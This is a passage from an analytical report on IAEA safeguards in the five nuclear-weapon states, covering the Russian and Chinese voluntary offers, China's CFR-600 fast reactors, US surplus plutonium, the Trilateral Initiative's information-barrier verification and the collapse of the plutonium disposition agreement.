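Article 34 of the Soviet agreement lets the government remove a facility from the list by giving notice, without stating a reason, just as the United States can. Both states can also take material out of a selected facility by notifying the IAEA, and neither agreement restricts what they do with it afterwards.

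The Soviet text requires accounting reports only from facilities that the IAEA has selected. Any other power station on the Soviet list sends the agency nothing, whereas a similar station on the British or French list would have to supply design information and accounts.

Unlike the Soviet agreement, China's does not require inspectors to use the same procedures as in a state without nuclear weapons. An inspector in Russia can ask for whatever the IAEA gets at a comparable German plant, but an inspector in China can rely only on the agreement itself. The practical difference may be small, because the Chinese text repeats much of the standard wording, including the right to independent measurements.

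Article 22 of the Chinese agreement is stronger. If China has promised a supplier that certain material will be under safeguards, it can ask the IAEA to apply them through the voluntary offer. It can also ask the agency to continue those safeguards if the agreement ends. This is useful for a country that imports reactors, and is further evidence that China had foreign suppliers in mind.

### Three facilities

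In 2024 the IAEA had one storage facility under safeguards in Russia, and one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2026* (Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 2026). *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2024) gives the same numbers for 2022. The Russian site is probably the store at Angarsk in Siberia, where Russia keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal fuel supply fails. None of the power stations or research reactors that the Soviet Union offered in 1985 was still under inspection.

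China offers many more facilities for safeguards than the IAEA inspects. It has submitted 30, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). They include pressurized water reactors (the most common type of power reactor), a heavy water reactor, research reactors, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line.

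Thirty facilities is a short list for an industry of this size. If China counts each reactor as one facility, as is usual, and at least four of the 30 are research reactors or fuel plants, the list includes at most 26 of the 57 power reactors and omits more than half. China has not explained how it chooses which facilities to list.

The IAEA selected the gas-cooled reactor and worked out with China how to safeguard this new type of plant. The reactor is probably the one Chinese power reactor in the 2024 figures. The choice makes sense for the IAEA, which will need to know how to inspect such reactors if other countries buy them, but it provides little evidence about whether China keeps its civilian and military programmes apart.

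For 2022, the IAEA concluded that nobody had withdrawn material from the selected facilities in France, Russia or Britain. It did not say this about China or the United States, so at least one of them probably did withdraw material, which both are allowed to do. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in these countries.

### Additional Protocols without access

China signed its Additional Protocol on 31 December 1998, and it took effect in March 2002, earlier than any other nuclear-weapon state's. The IAEA published Russia's in January 2008, on its page for *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985*. Both countries agreed to supply additional information, but neither accepted complementary access, the IAEA's right in most states to visit further locations at short notice.

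If satellite images showed a new building next to the safeguarded enrichment plant in China, inspectors could ask what it was for, but China's protocol would give them no right to enter. In Japan, they could ask to enter such a building within a day or less. China's protocol also gives inspectors no right to visit uranium mines, research laboratories or centrifuge factories.

The Soviet agreement allows special inspections, which can go beyond the usual places if the IAEA lacks the information it needs to do its job. But that job is to watch the material in selected facilities, so a suspicion about some other site would probably not justify a special inspection.

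Reports from Russia and China can still help the IAEA in other countries. If China reported selling centrifuge parts to a country without nuclear weapons, the IAEA could look for the parts there and ask questions if that country had not declared them. A protocol without access can therefore help the IAEA find a secret programme in the buyer's country but not in China, so Russia and China lose little by accepting one.

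### The fast reactors on Changbiao Island

The most difficult case is a pair of Chinese CFR-600 reactors on Changbiao Island in Fujian province. Construction began on the first in 2017 and the second in 2020, according to *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, by Albright, Burkhard and colleagues. In October 2023 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation saw steam from a ventilation stack in satellite images and concluded that the first reactor was ready to start. Images from August 2024 to April 2025 show that reactor discharging cooling water. Albright and colleagues think it is operating or about to, although long tests of the cooling system would look the same from above.

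A fast reactor can make more plutonium than it uses. A "blanket" of almost pure uranium-238 surrounds its core. Neutrons escaping from the core turn some of this uranium into plutonium-239, the isotope that works best in weapons. If operators take the blanket out early, little of the plutonium has time to absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which bomb designers try to avoid. Weapon-grade plutonium contains less than 6% plutonium-240, and Albright and colleagues expect the blanket's plutonium to contain less than 3%.

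China has not published how much plutonium the blanket will yield, so outsiders have to estimate it from older reactors. The French Superphénix was twice as powerful as the CFR-600 and was designed to make 330 kg a year, which suggests 165 kg a year for one CFR-600. A more sophisticated calculation based on the Japanese Monju reactor gives 130 kg. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kg, so one reactor would produce 16 to 20 significant quantities a year.

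China could increase its supply of weapon-grade plutonium by blending. If a kilogram of blanket plutonium is 97% plutonium-239, China could add 0.75 kg of plutonium that is only 90% plutonium-239, and the mixture would still be weapon-grade at 94%.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates that China already has 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. At 148 kg a year, the middle of the range, one reactor would need about 20 years of full-power operation to match that, and two would need about ten. Blending would cut the time for two reactors to roughly six years. New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile*, by critics from both American parties, warned that the two reactors would give China another 1,440 kg, which is about five years of their combined output at 148 kg a year each, without blending.

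It is uncertain whether China needs more plutonium. Its existing stock would provide 1.9 kg for each of the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon projects, or 2.9 kg each for 1,000 warheads. Outsiders do not know how much plutonium a Chinese warhead contains, but Albright and colleagues think China will probably need a new source if it wants more than 1,000 warheads.

Besides the fast reactors, China has another possible source of plutonium, an old military reactor at Plant 821 in Guangyuan that probably stopped production around 1989. Albright and colleagues see signs of maintenance there and possibly of recent operation, though they consider this evidence highly uncertain. They estimate that the reactor could make 160 to 200 kg of plutonium a year. If China did restart it, inspections on Changbiao Island would not limit China's arsenal, but they could still show whether a civilian reactor was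 contributing to it.

### Civilian by description

China presents the CFR-600 as a civilian reactor that will help it reach carbon neutrality. The civilian case is reasonable, since fast reactors can get much more energy out of uranium. China plans to recover plutonium from used fuel and burn it regularly in these reactors by the mid-2030s. A blanket is also normal in a breeder reactor and does not by itself indicate a weapons programme.

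But the Pentagon says that China has also called the CFR-600 a "national defense investment project", subject to the rules for military nuclear facilities. American intelligence officials forecast that plutonium from the reactor could help China expand its arsenal as much as fourfold in 12 years, according to The Japan Times (2023). The same article quotes Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who thought the programme might well be purely civilian but was worried because China had stopped reporting its civilian plutonium.

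Several countries send the IAEA yearly figures for these stocks under voluntary guidelines from the late 1990s. China's first report of separated civilian plutonium listed 13.8 kg at the end of 2010, and its last listed 40.9 kg at the end of 2016. The International Panel on Fissile Materials found no Chinese declarations for 2017 to 2023. The blanket of a CFR-600 reactor could produce 40.9 kg in three or four months, so the reports stopped before they would have become very informative.

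China says it practises as much nuclear transparency as its security permits. In its 2026 report to NPT members, it argues that transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's circumstances, and that too much can damage strategic stability. This position is coherent, and China did not break a treaty by stopping its plutonium reports. But it is hard to see why the size of a genuinely civilian stock should be a security secret, especially as China had published the figure for several years.

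China does not seem to have offered the fast reactors for safeguards either. The types of facility in its 2026 report do not include a CFR-600 or a reprocessing plant. The list may be incomplete, because the report introduces it with "including", and the research reactors might include China's small experimental fast reactor. But in 2024 the IAEA had no Chinese reprocessing plant under safeguards, and almost certainly no CFR-600, because the number of Chinese power reactors under safeguards had stayed at one since before the first CFR-600 started up.

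Reprocessing plants are at least as important to inspect as the reactors, because plutonium in a blanket is useless for weapons until someone separates it. In 1987 China's vice premier, Li Peng, announced a plan to end military reprocessing at Plant 404 and build a civilian plant. China is now building another reprocessing plant in Gansu province. Albright and colleagues think the existing civilian capacity could also handle most of the blanket, which is easier to process than ordinary spent fuel if operators remove it early. An inspector who saw only the reactor could count the blanket assemblies as they left, but would not know whether their plutonium went into new fuel or warheads.

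### What Russia could enforce

China did accept a peaceful-use condition from Russia on its first CFR-600 reactor. The two countries signed a cooperation agreement for that reactor in December 2018. Russia supplied important equipment and contracted to provide highly enriched uranium fuel for the first seven years. Albright and colleagues point out that the agreement covers only the first reactor, so the condition may not apply to the second.

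Even for the first reactor, the condition works only if Russia notices a violation and is willing to act on it. Albright and colleagues doubt both, because Russia relies on China to buy its oil and to supply goods it needs for its war against Ukraine. They suggest that France and the United States also ask for assurances, because future CFR-600 fuel may contain plutonium from reactors based on French or American technology.

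China might also read the condition narrowly. If the blanket uranium is Chinese, China could argue that only the Russian fuel has to stay in peaceful use, even though neutrons from that fuel made the plutonium. The preamble of 1988 and China's Atomic Energy Law, in force since January 2026, both include a promise to use nuclear imports peacefully. According to the Chinese government's summary, the law guarantees this for "imported and exported items", which leaves unclear who has a say over plutonium made from Chinese uranium in a reactor with Russian fuel.

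IAEA safeguards would make a diversion easier to notice. If China listed the first CFR-600 and the reprocessing plants, and the IAEA selected them, inspectors could follow the blanket from the reactor to the separated plutonium. China could still withdraw the plutonium for weapons, but it would have to notify the IAEA. The IAEA may pass specific information of this kind to its Board of Governors, where Russia, France and the United States have seats. Those governments could then ask whether China had broken its promises to them.

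## Weapons material declared surplus and opened to inspection

All the voluntary offers exclude weapons programmes, but in the 1990s the United States took some material out of its programme and invited the IAEA to inspect it. Inspectors began with about 12 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, in forms that revealed no secrets. The United States, Russia and the IAEA then spent six years working out how to inspect warhead components too, but never used the result. The United States and Russia also each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but Russia abandoned the agreement before its inspections began.

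### Clinton's offer of 1993

On 27 September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put fissile material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, he wanted to show that the United States was dismantling warheads openly and permanently. His administration used the existing voluntary offer, adding the storage sites to the US list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA selected them for inspection.

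The Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of American officials from several agencies, decided how much material was needed for defence and therefore how much was surplus. *US fissile material initiatives*, an article by McGoldrick, a State Department official, explains that some of the surplus was in buildings still used for weapons work, so staff had to separate it from the other material before inspectors could come in.

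The IAEA inspected about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in September 1994. It first inspected plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state, that December, according to *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on United States excess fissile material*, a conference paper. It later inspected plutonium at Rocky Flats, Colorado. Together, the two plutonium sites had about 2 tonnes under safeguards, or 250 significant quantities. The voluntary offer allowed the United States to take the Oak Ridge uranium back for nuclear explosives, but the United States told the IAEA that it would not.

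Most of the surplus had not yet been inspected five years after Clinton's speech. The figures below come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Efforts to place excess military fissile materials under international controls* (1998).

| American surplus, July 1998 | Tonnes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium at Hanford and Rocky Flats | 2 | Under IAEA safeguards |
| Other plutonium, mostly in unclassified forms | 15 | Offered in 1997 |
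| Plutonium mostly in warhead components | 33 | Waiting for a new inspection method |
| Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge | 10 | Under IAEA safeguards |
| Enriched uranium at Portsmouth | 13 | Diluted to low enrichment, with IAEA verification |
| Other enriched uranium on offer | 50 | To be verified when it reached a commercial processor |
| Enriched uranium not yet offered | 101 | Undecided |

About 5% of the surplus was under continuing safeguards, and it was the part easiest to show to foreigners. Two-thirds of the plutonium was mostly in secret shapes, such as the "pits" at the core of warheads. In the mid-1990s the United States had no plant that could convert these shapes into less sensitive forms.

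Britain placed 4.4 tonnes of surplus plutonium under Euratom safeguards in 1998, of which only 0.3 tonnes was weapon-grade. Russia said it would open up to 50 tonnes of plutonium once the new inspection method was ready. It was also diluting up to 500 tonnes of weapons uranium for sale as American reactor fuel, and had diluted 40 tonnes by mid-1998. American inspectors, not the IAEA, monitored that work. The Institute for Science and International Security lists no surplus material offered by France or China.

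In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to consider extending their voluntary offers to all nuclear material except that with direct national security significance. The American offer already had this scope, so only Russia would have had to change its offer, which it never did.

### What remains under safeguards

In the early 2000s, according to DTIRP, IAEA inspectors visited four American sites every month: Oak Ridge, Hanford, Savannah River in South Carolina, and a factory in Lynchburg, Virginia, that held enriched uranium the United States had removed from Kazakhstan in 1994. The Department of Energy then moved much of its surplus to Savannah River. The site's fact sheet, *K Area Complex*, lists plutonium from Hanford and Rocky Flats and enriched uranium from Oak Ridge among the material moved there.

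According to Savannah River National Laboratory (2020), the K-Area vault at Savannah River was the only American site still under IAEA inspection in 2020, and inspectors had been going there for almost twenty years. It is unclear how many tonnes the inspections now cover. The last firm figure is 2 tonnes of plutonium, recorded in 1998, and consolidation may have changed the amount since.

The United States has declared much more plutonium surplus. Its declaration for the end of 2022, in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/549/Add.6/25*, gives a total of 61.9 tonnes, including 0.4 tonnes taken in from other countries. Of this total, 49.2 tonnes was still separated, 7.8 tonnes was in spent fuel, 4.7 tonnes had been discarded as waste, and 0.2 tonnes had decayed. World Nuclear News' *US details plutonium stocks* (2012) put the total US stock at just over 95 tonnes, so the government has declared well over half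 of it surplus.

A declaration of this kind is a promise about how material will be used and does not by itself open the material to inspection. At the end of 2024, the countries that report civilian plutonium declared about 379 tonnes, but only 146 tonnes was under IAEA or Euratom safeguards, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The countries have given various undertakings not to use the other 232 tonnes for military purposes.

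### Measuring a warhead component without learning its design

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996, after a Russian proposal, to try to open the classified part of the surplus to inspection. Their experts met about five times a year. They settled on accepting classified items without trying to prove that these came from warheads. They had also considered a narrower option, inspecting only unclassified material, which would have needed no new system. A broader option was to follow whole warheads from the moment soldiers took them off their missiles.

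That choice made the inspectors' work much easier. An inspector would have to compare an object with a secret template to show that it is a real warhead component. To confirm that a state has given up 3 kg of weapons plutonium, the inspector needs to know only that the plutonium is there and that nobody takes it back, because its previous use doesn't affect how many bombs the state could build with it.

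Even so, the experts found no ordinary measurement that was safe. The gamma rays from a container reveal the proportions of the isotopes inside, and a neutron count reveals how much plutonium there is. An inspector who saw the raw data could learn the amount and exact composition of the plutonium in an American or Russian warhead. Neither government wanted to reveal this, and the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire weapons. The group's solution was to make the full measurement but hide the result. In *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, describes how the group arrived at this solution.

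An operator would place the sealed container inside a closed measuring system, which would apply three tests.

1. *Is there plutonium?* A gamma-ray detector looks for the energies that only plutonium gives off.

2. *Is it weapons-grade?* The same detector compares two isotopes. The item passes if it has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

3. *Is there enough of it?* Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons almost at once. A counter picks out these bursts and estimates the mass of plutonium-240, and the isotope ratio then gives the mass of all the plutonium. The item passes if this exceeds a minimum agreed for the site.

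In an invented example, a container holds 4 kg of plutonium, of which 6% is plutonium-240 and the rest plutonium-239, and the agreed minimum is 2 kg. The ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is 94 to 6, or nearly 16, which is above ten. The neutron counter measures 0.24 kg of plutonium-240, and 0.24 ÷ 0.06 gives a total of 4 kg, above the minimum. The inspector sees three green lights, and would see the same three if the container held 3 kg or 5 kg.

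The "information barrier" is the hardware that keeps the numbers inside the system and lets out only the pass or fail signals. It also blocks outside signals that might interfere with the measurement. If anyone opens the equipment, a watchdog circuit disables it.

A ratio of ten between plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 allows an item to contain about 9% plutonium-240. Shea describes weapons plutonium as generally at least 93% plutonium-239, which leaves no more than 7% for plutonium-240. The looser limit still excludes typical plutonium from power stations, and it reveals less about the material in actual warheads than a tighter one would.

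Pass-or-fail results are of little use for ordinary accounting, however. If a thousand containers each pass a test for at least 2 kg of plutonium, inspectors know that the total is at least 2 tonnes, but it could be 4. If the state then melted down the contents and handed over 2.5 tonnes of unclassified plutonium, the inspectors could not tell from the test results whether any was missing.

The experts therefore planned to monitor everything that crossed the boundary of a conversion plant. Inspectors would check the sealed containers going in and use ordinary safeguards measurements on the material coming out. Once a year they would enter the plant, with some things hidden from view, to check that no components had piled up inside and that nobody had made a hidden exit.

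They also accepted a lower standard of detection than the IAEA uses elsewhere. Shea's 2008 article *The Trilateral Initiative* reports that the group assumed that losing about 1% of the monitored stock could have strategic importance, although it never formally adopted the figure. For 34 tonnes, 1% is 340 kg, or more than 40 significant quantities, whereas inspectors in a state without nuclear weapons try to detect the loss of one. The lower standard is reasonable for countries that already have thousands of warheads, because a few more would hardly change what they could do.

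### Who could trust the equipment

The inspected state feared that the measuring system might record secrets, while the IAEA feared that it might show a green light regardless of what was in the container. The more thoroughly the information barrier hid the data, the harder it became for inspectors to rule out a hidden switch that could trigger a false pass.

*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) says that if the IAEA supplied the equipment, American or Russian security officials would examine it using undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then have to make sure that they had not altered it. If they rejected it, they might give no reason or never send it back. The group decided that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but that each system would be manufactured in the country where it would be used.

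The plan also called for reference samples, including some that should pass each test and some that should fail. These would reveal a system that always indicated a pass, but perhaps not one with a switch that the host could turn on after the trial. In 2001 Shea still considered authentication the IAEA's hardest task.

American and Russian laboratories kept working after the initiative ended and demonstrated a prototype for plutonium in 2009. It showed red and green lights as planned and satisfied the Russian security officials. The demonstration is good evidence that two nuclear rivals can agree on a machine that measures secret objects, and is why people have proposed similar methods for AI hardware. But the IAEA, which would have had to rely on the results, never authenticated the prototype. The initiative also produced no equivalent for highly enriched uranium, which made up most of the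 American surplus by weight.

### An agreement without a right of withdrawal

The lawyers drafted a model agreement alongside the technical work, and by late 2001 it was in its ninth draft. Russia and the United States would each decide which material to submit and when. Once they had submitted it, they could not withdraw it, and inspections would be compulsory. IAEA monitoring could end only in limited circumstances, such as when the material had been used up or diluted so much that recovering it was no longer practical. If a state exported the material, safeguards would continue in the importing country.

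The IAEA's staff had looked at using the existing voluntary offers instead. These let the states choose what to submit, and the IAEA inspected only when it had the money, neither of which suited a disarmament agreement. The offers also assumed that a state would declare the properties of its material and let inspectors measure them freely, which was impossible for a pit. Amendments could have solved these problems, but the staff thought that amendments would contradict the agreements they were attached to and look like special favours for the nuclear-weapon states.

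In November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to accepting the model. By then the Bush administration had rejected the 2000 NPT conference's disarmament programme, which included the initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than Yeltsin's had been. In September 2002 the three parties declared the study a success and closed it. They left Russia and the United States to make their own agreements with the IAEA, and neither has done so.

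Money was probably not the main obstacle. By one unofficial estimate, inspections would have cost $10 million a year, or $200 million over 20 years, compared with the $8.6 billion that the two countries then expected to spend on disposing of their plutonium. The parties had also not agreed on authentication or on when plutonium counted as irrecoverable, though Mayhew thinks they could have settled both with more time.

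Mayhew blames the failure mainly on bad timing. That is probably too generous, because the governments could have returned to the model in any later year. The United States had said it would move the K-Area vault from the voluntary offer to the new terms once they took effect. The new terms never took effect, so inspectors kept visiting under the voluntary offer, which let the United States withdraw the plutonium.

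### The plutonium agreement and Russia's withdrawal

In August and September 2000 the two governments signed the Plutonium Management and DispositionAgreement, in which each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Shea thinks the agreement drew attention away from the Trilateral Initiative. A different American team negotiated it with Russia, and the IAEA heard about it only when the talks were nearly over.

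The agreement's verification terms were much less developed than its disposal plans. It allowed for IAEA verification and called for "early consultations" with the agency, which had still not taken place in 2008. It had no procedure for inspecting plutonium in classified forms. The parties expected most of the 34 tonnes on each side to come under the Trilateral Initiative, so when the initiative closed, the agreement lost the system meant to cover pits.

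The main plan was to burn the plutonium in reactors as mixed-oxide fuel. This uses up some of the plutonium and changes the mix of isotopes in the rest, which makes it less suitable for weapons. The United States later decided, without Russia's consent, to mix its plutonium with other material and bury it. Dilution doesn't change the isotopes, so anyone who recovered and purified the plutonium could use it in a warhead again. Russian experts had already raised a similar objection to sealing plutonium in glass with radioactive waste.

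*Mining for the Bomb* (Tracy and Ewing, 2022) argues that buried plutonium could be recovered quickly and secretly, for example by dissolving the surrounding salt and pumping out the solution. Many analysts had thought recovery would require a large, visible mine. If the paper is right, Russia had a legitimate technical complaint. But the United States would have little reason to dig up diluted plutonium while it still had 35 to 40 tonnes that it had never declared surplus. American negotiators made the same point about the glass.

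President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions of the United States". In October 2025 he signed a law that ended Russia's participation. Sources disagree about whether the agreement ever took effect. Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025) says it did, in 2011. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that it did not, because Russia never officially published its ratification law. That would explain why the 2025 law denounces the agreement and not the law that ratified it.

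Putin's 2016 decree also states that Russia will not use the plutonium for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose. The 2025 law does not mention the decree, so IPFM thinks this promise probably still applies, though its legal status is unclear. No international inspector checks whether Russia keeps the promise, and Putin could revoke it with another decree.

The United States continued without Russia. Late in 2016 it began talks with the IAEA about monitoring the dilution at Savannah River of 6 tonnes of plutonium that the agreement did not cover, according to the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor. In April 2024 it formally chose to dilute and bury the other 34 tonnes, according to a trade report reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group. The combined plan therefore covers 40 tonnes, and officials want as much IAEA monitoring of it as possible, according to *Declarations, Verification,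 and Disposition Tracking* (Allender, Maxted and Gardner, 2024).

That plan may already be out of date. In October 2025 the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch reported, in *“Unleashing Plutonium Proliferation” Report Released by SRS Watch* (2025), that the Department of Energy intended to release 19.7 tonnes of plutonium for reactor fuel. The group opposes this because it would bring weapons plutonium into civilian industry. Using the plutonium as fuel would also partly return to the method that Russia had wanted the United States to keep.

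### Whether "surplus" extended oversight

This was arguably a real extension of oversight, because inspectors saw weapons-usable material from a weapons programme, some of it at sites that had made bombs. Earlier inspections in the United States had covered power stations and fuel factories, which had much less military importance. The quantities declared surplus are also large. The 49.2 tonnes of separated plutonium would be enough for about 6,000 weapons at 8 kg each, so giving it up permanently would limit how far the United States could rebuild its arsenal.

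However, the country that owned the material controlled every important decision. American officials decided how much plutonium defence required, which part of the surplus inspectors could see, and later how to dispose of it. They kept the legal right to take inspected material back. Inspectors at K-Area can confirm what is in the vault, but they learn nothing about the plutonium that the United States kept for weapons. Russia controlled its surplus even more completely, because it declared an amount surplus but let no IAEA inspector see the material.

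The second reading fits what happened better, mainly because the owner could still withdraw the material. The Trilateral Initiative accepted that a state will always decide what to give up, but its draft agreement would have permanently ended the owner's control once the material was submitted. Under the voluntary offer, the United States could still take back the K-Area plutonium for defence. Its promise not to use the Oak Ridge uranium in explosives made withdrawing that material politically harder, but inspectors had no right to block a removal.

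## What the nuclear arrangements have in common and what they achieved

Every arrangement that covers a nuclear-weapon state lets the state decide where its military sector begins and remove material for defence, as the United States can with the plutonium at K-Area. The inspectorate can choose what to inspect only from what remains.

| Arrangement | Who lists what is open | Who selects | What the state may take out | What inspectors verify |
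|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom in France | No list: all civil material is open, but France decides what it assigns to defence | European Commission | Whatever France assigns to defence | That material stays in its declared use and users keep to suppliers' conditions |
| American offer | The United States, which must list every facility without direct national security significance | IAEA | Any material or facility, for any reason | That material leaves selected facilities only as the agreement allows |
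| British offer | Britain, which must include everything except national security exclusions | IAEA | Material or facilities, for national security reasons | Same as the American offer |
| French offer | France, as it chooses | IAEA | Any material or facility, for any reason | Same |
| Russian offer | Russia, as it chooses | IAEA | Any material or facility, for any reason | Same |
| Chinese offer | China, as it chooses | IAEA | Any material or facility, for any reason | Same |

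On paper, Britain offered the most, and Russia and China the least. These differences have had surprisingly little effect on how much the IAEA inspects, because once a list contains more plants than the agency can afford to visit, making it longer changes very little. Britain offered nearly all its civil material and France only what it designates, yet each had three facilities under safeguards in 2024. The United States, which has the longest list, had one.

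The Additional Protocols differ more in practice. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, the American protocol has access provisions similar to those for states without nuclear weapons. Britain and France accepted limited access, and Russia and China accepted none.

### Ten facilities

In 2024 the IAEA had ten facilities under safeguards in the five states. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace takes the breakdown from the IAEA's annual report:

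- Britain had an enrichment plant and two stores.
- France had a reprocessing plant, an enrichment plant and a fuel factory.
- China had a power reactor and an enrichment plant.
- Russia and the United States had one store each.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 places worldwide that year. In 2025, it carried out nearly 3,000 at more than 1,400 places, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* on the Egyptian news site elbalad.news.

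Ten out of 1,300 is less than 1%, but the two counts measure different things. The worldwide total includes "locations outside facilities", such as university laboratories that hold only a little nuclear material, while the ten are all full facilities. The worldwide total also counts places where inspectors did some work during the year, whereas the ten are places where safeguards applied or safeguarded material was present. In both counts, the huge reprocessing plant at La Hague and a small research reactor would each count as one.

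The number of visits is also small. Figures from France and Britain, which cover six of the ten facilities, add up to 47 visits for 2024, less than 1.6% of the IAEA's field checks worldwide.

India makes a fairer comparison, because the same annual report counts its facilities in the same way. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, but it had 16 facilities under safeguards, more than the five nuclear-weapon states combined. Pakistan had ten. India had a strong reason to open its civilian plants to inspection, since it wanted foreign fuel and reactors after decades of restrictions on nuclear trade.

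The nuclear-weapon states are also a low priority in the IAEA's newer way of planning inspections. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that analysts work out how a state could get material for a weapon and how long each route would take, then concentrate inspections on routes that are short or involve sensitive material. By mid-2025 they had applied the refined method to 45 states, and the IAEA was adapting it for other states with comprehensive agreements. Only after that will the IAEA consider using it in states with voluntary offers. This order makes sense because the method is meant to help keep other states from getting weapons material, which the five nuclear-weapon states already have.

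### What the IAEA concludes each year

For 2024, the IAEA found "no indication of the undeclared withdrawal from safeguards" of material in the selected facilities. It concluded that this material "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as the agreements allow. According to elbalad.news, it reached essentially the same conclusion for 2025.

The word "undeclared" makes this a very modest finding. It would stay the same if Russia gave notice and emptied its only store under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA does not claim that the five nuclear-weapon states kept their civilian and military programmes apart, and it says nothing about plants it did not select for safeguards.

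The IAEA can say more about most other countries, as its conclusions for 2024 show:

| What the IAEA concluded | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities | 92 |
| Material and other items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities | 3 (India, Israel and Pakistan) |
| Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 (the nuclear-weapon states) |
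| No conclusion | 15 |

The 15 states at the bottom have little or no nuclear material and still use an old protocol that limits what the IAEA can check.

The IAEA's conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan is also narrow, since it covers only items under safeguards. But unlike the conclusion for China, it does not include the possibility that material may have been withdrawn from safeguards with permission. So a company that sold uranium for a safeguarded Pakistani reactor learns more about its uranium from the conclusion than it would if the reactor were in China.

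### Did the offers win support for the NPT?

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says the American and British offers were "instrumental" in getting key industrialised countries to accept the treaty, citing public statements by West Germany, Japan and others that stressed their importance. This is fairly weak evidence, because governments often praise a concession they have just won, even if they would have gone ahead without it. The bureau is also part of the government that made one of the offers.

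The dates fit the claim only in part.

| Country | Signed the NPT | Ratified it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 |
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 |

The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980, so all three countries ratified before the IAEA had inspected any plant under either agreement. The promise of inspections may have persuaded them to ratify, but the inspections came too late to do so. Johnson had made his promise conditional on safeguards applying under the treaty, so the other countries had to accept safeguards first.

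The offers also do not explain why ratification took more than five years. A better explanation is that Euratom's members without nuclear weapons wanted to keep their own inspectorate, and held back from ratifying until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how to work together. The two organisations and the member states signed that agreement in April 1973. Japan then wanted terms as good as Euratom's, and had largely secured them before it ratified. Japan's complaint was also partly commercial, but it was about equal treatment with Europeans, which inspections in the United States could not provide.

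Security mattered at least as much. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty about five weeks after Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, became chancellor. On signing, it declared that it expected NATO to keep guaranteeing its security. Japan relied on American protection, and some conservatives in its ruling party were reluctant to give up the option of a bomb. IAEA inspections of American fuel factories, however many there were, could not have resolved these security concerns for either government.

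The model safeguards agreement of 1971 also dealt with the industrial complaint more directly than the offers did. It limited inspections and protected trade secrets in every country that accepted it, so companies had less to fear even if their American rivals were not inspected at all.

Still, the offers were probably more than a courtesy. West Germany, Italy and Japan had all signed the NPT by the time they backed Australia's plan for carrying out the offers cheaply, so they probably still cared whether American and British plants were inspected. But they settled for inspections at a few of their competitors' plants, which suggests they wanted a visible gesture of fairness more than equal treatment.

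The offers can therefore reasonably be called "instrumental" in 1967 and 1968, when the dispute over inspections was holding up the treaty. They are a much less convincing explanation for its ratification.

The French and Soviet offers came too late to influence these three countries. Both governments said they wanted to encourage more states to accept safeguards, and many more did in the following decades. But the Cold War ended in the same period, and several countries that joined the NPT in those years had changed their governments or their security policies. Inspections of a research reactor near Moscow probably contributed little to the increase.

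### Practice, new methods and openness

The offers have more clearly helped the IAEA learn about new kinds of plant. Unannounced visits like those at the Portsmouth centrifuge plant became a standard part of safeguards at centrifuge plants in countries without nuclear weapons. China's gas-cooled reactor, whose fuel comes in thousands of small balls, is a more recent example. Inspectors cannot count these balls the way they count ordinary fuel assemblies, and the IAEA is preparing for more reactors of this type.

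Inspectors presumably also gain experience at La Hague that they could get in few other places. Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that has built a reprocessing plant of comparable size.

The IAEA can get much of this help without the offers, though. All five nuclear-weapon states and 19 other countries take part in its research and development programme for safeguards. Experts from four of the five helped it define the model secret plant it uses to plan inspections. The new procedures that the IAEA reported approving in the year to June 2025 were for plants in Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The offers are most useful when a new technology appears first in a nuclear-weapon state, which does not happen often.

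The results for openness are mixed. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, Britain can say that all its enrichment and reprocessing since 1998 has taken place under safeguards. This is a strong statement because enrichment and reprocessing plants are the ones that could make new material for weapons, and foreign inspectors have been able to check at least some of them.

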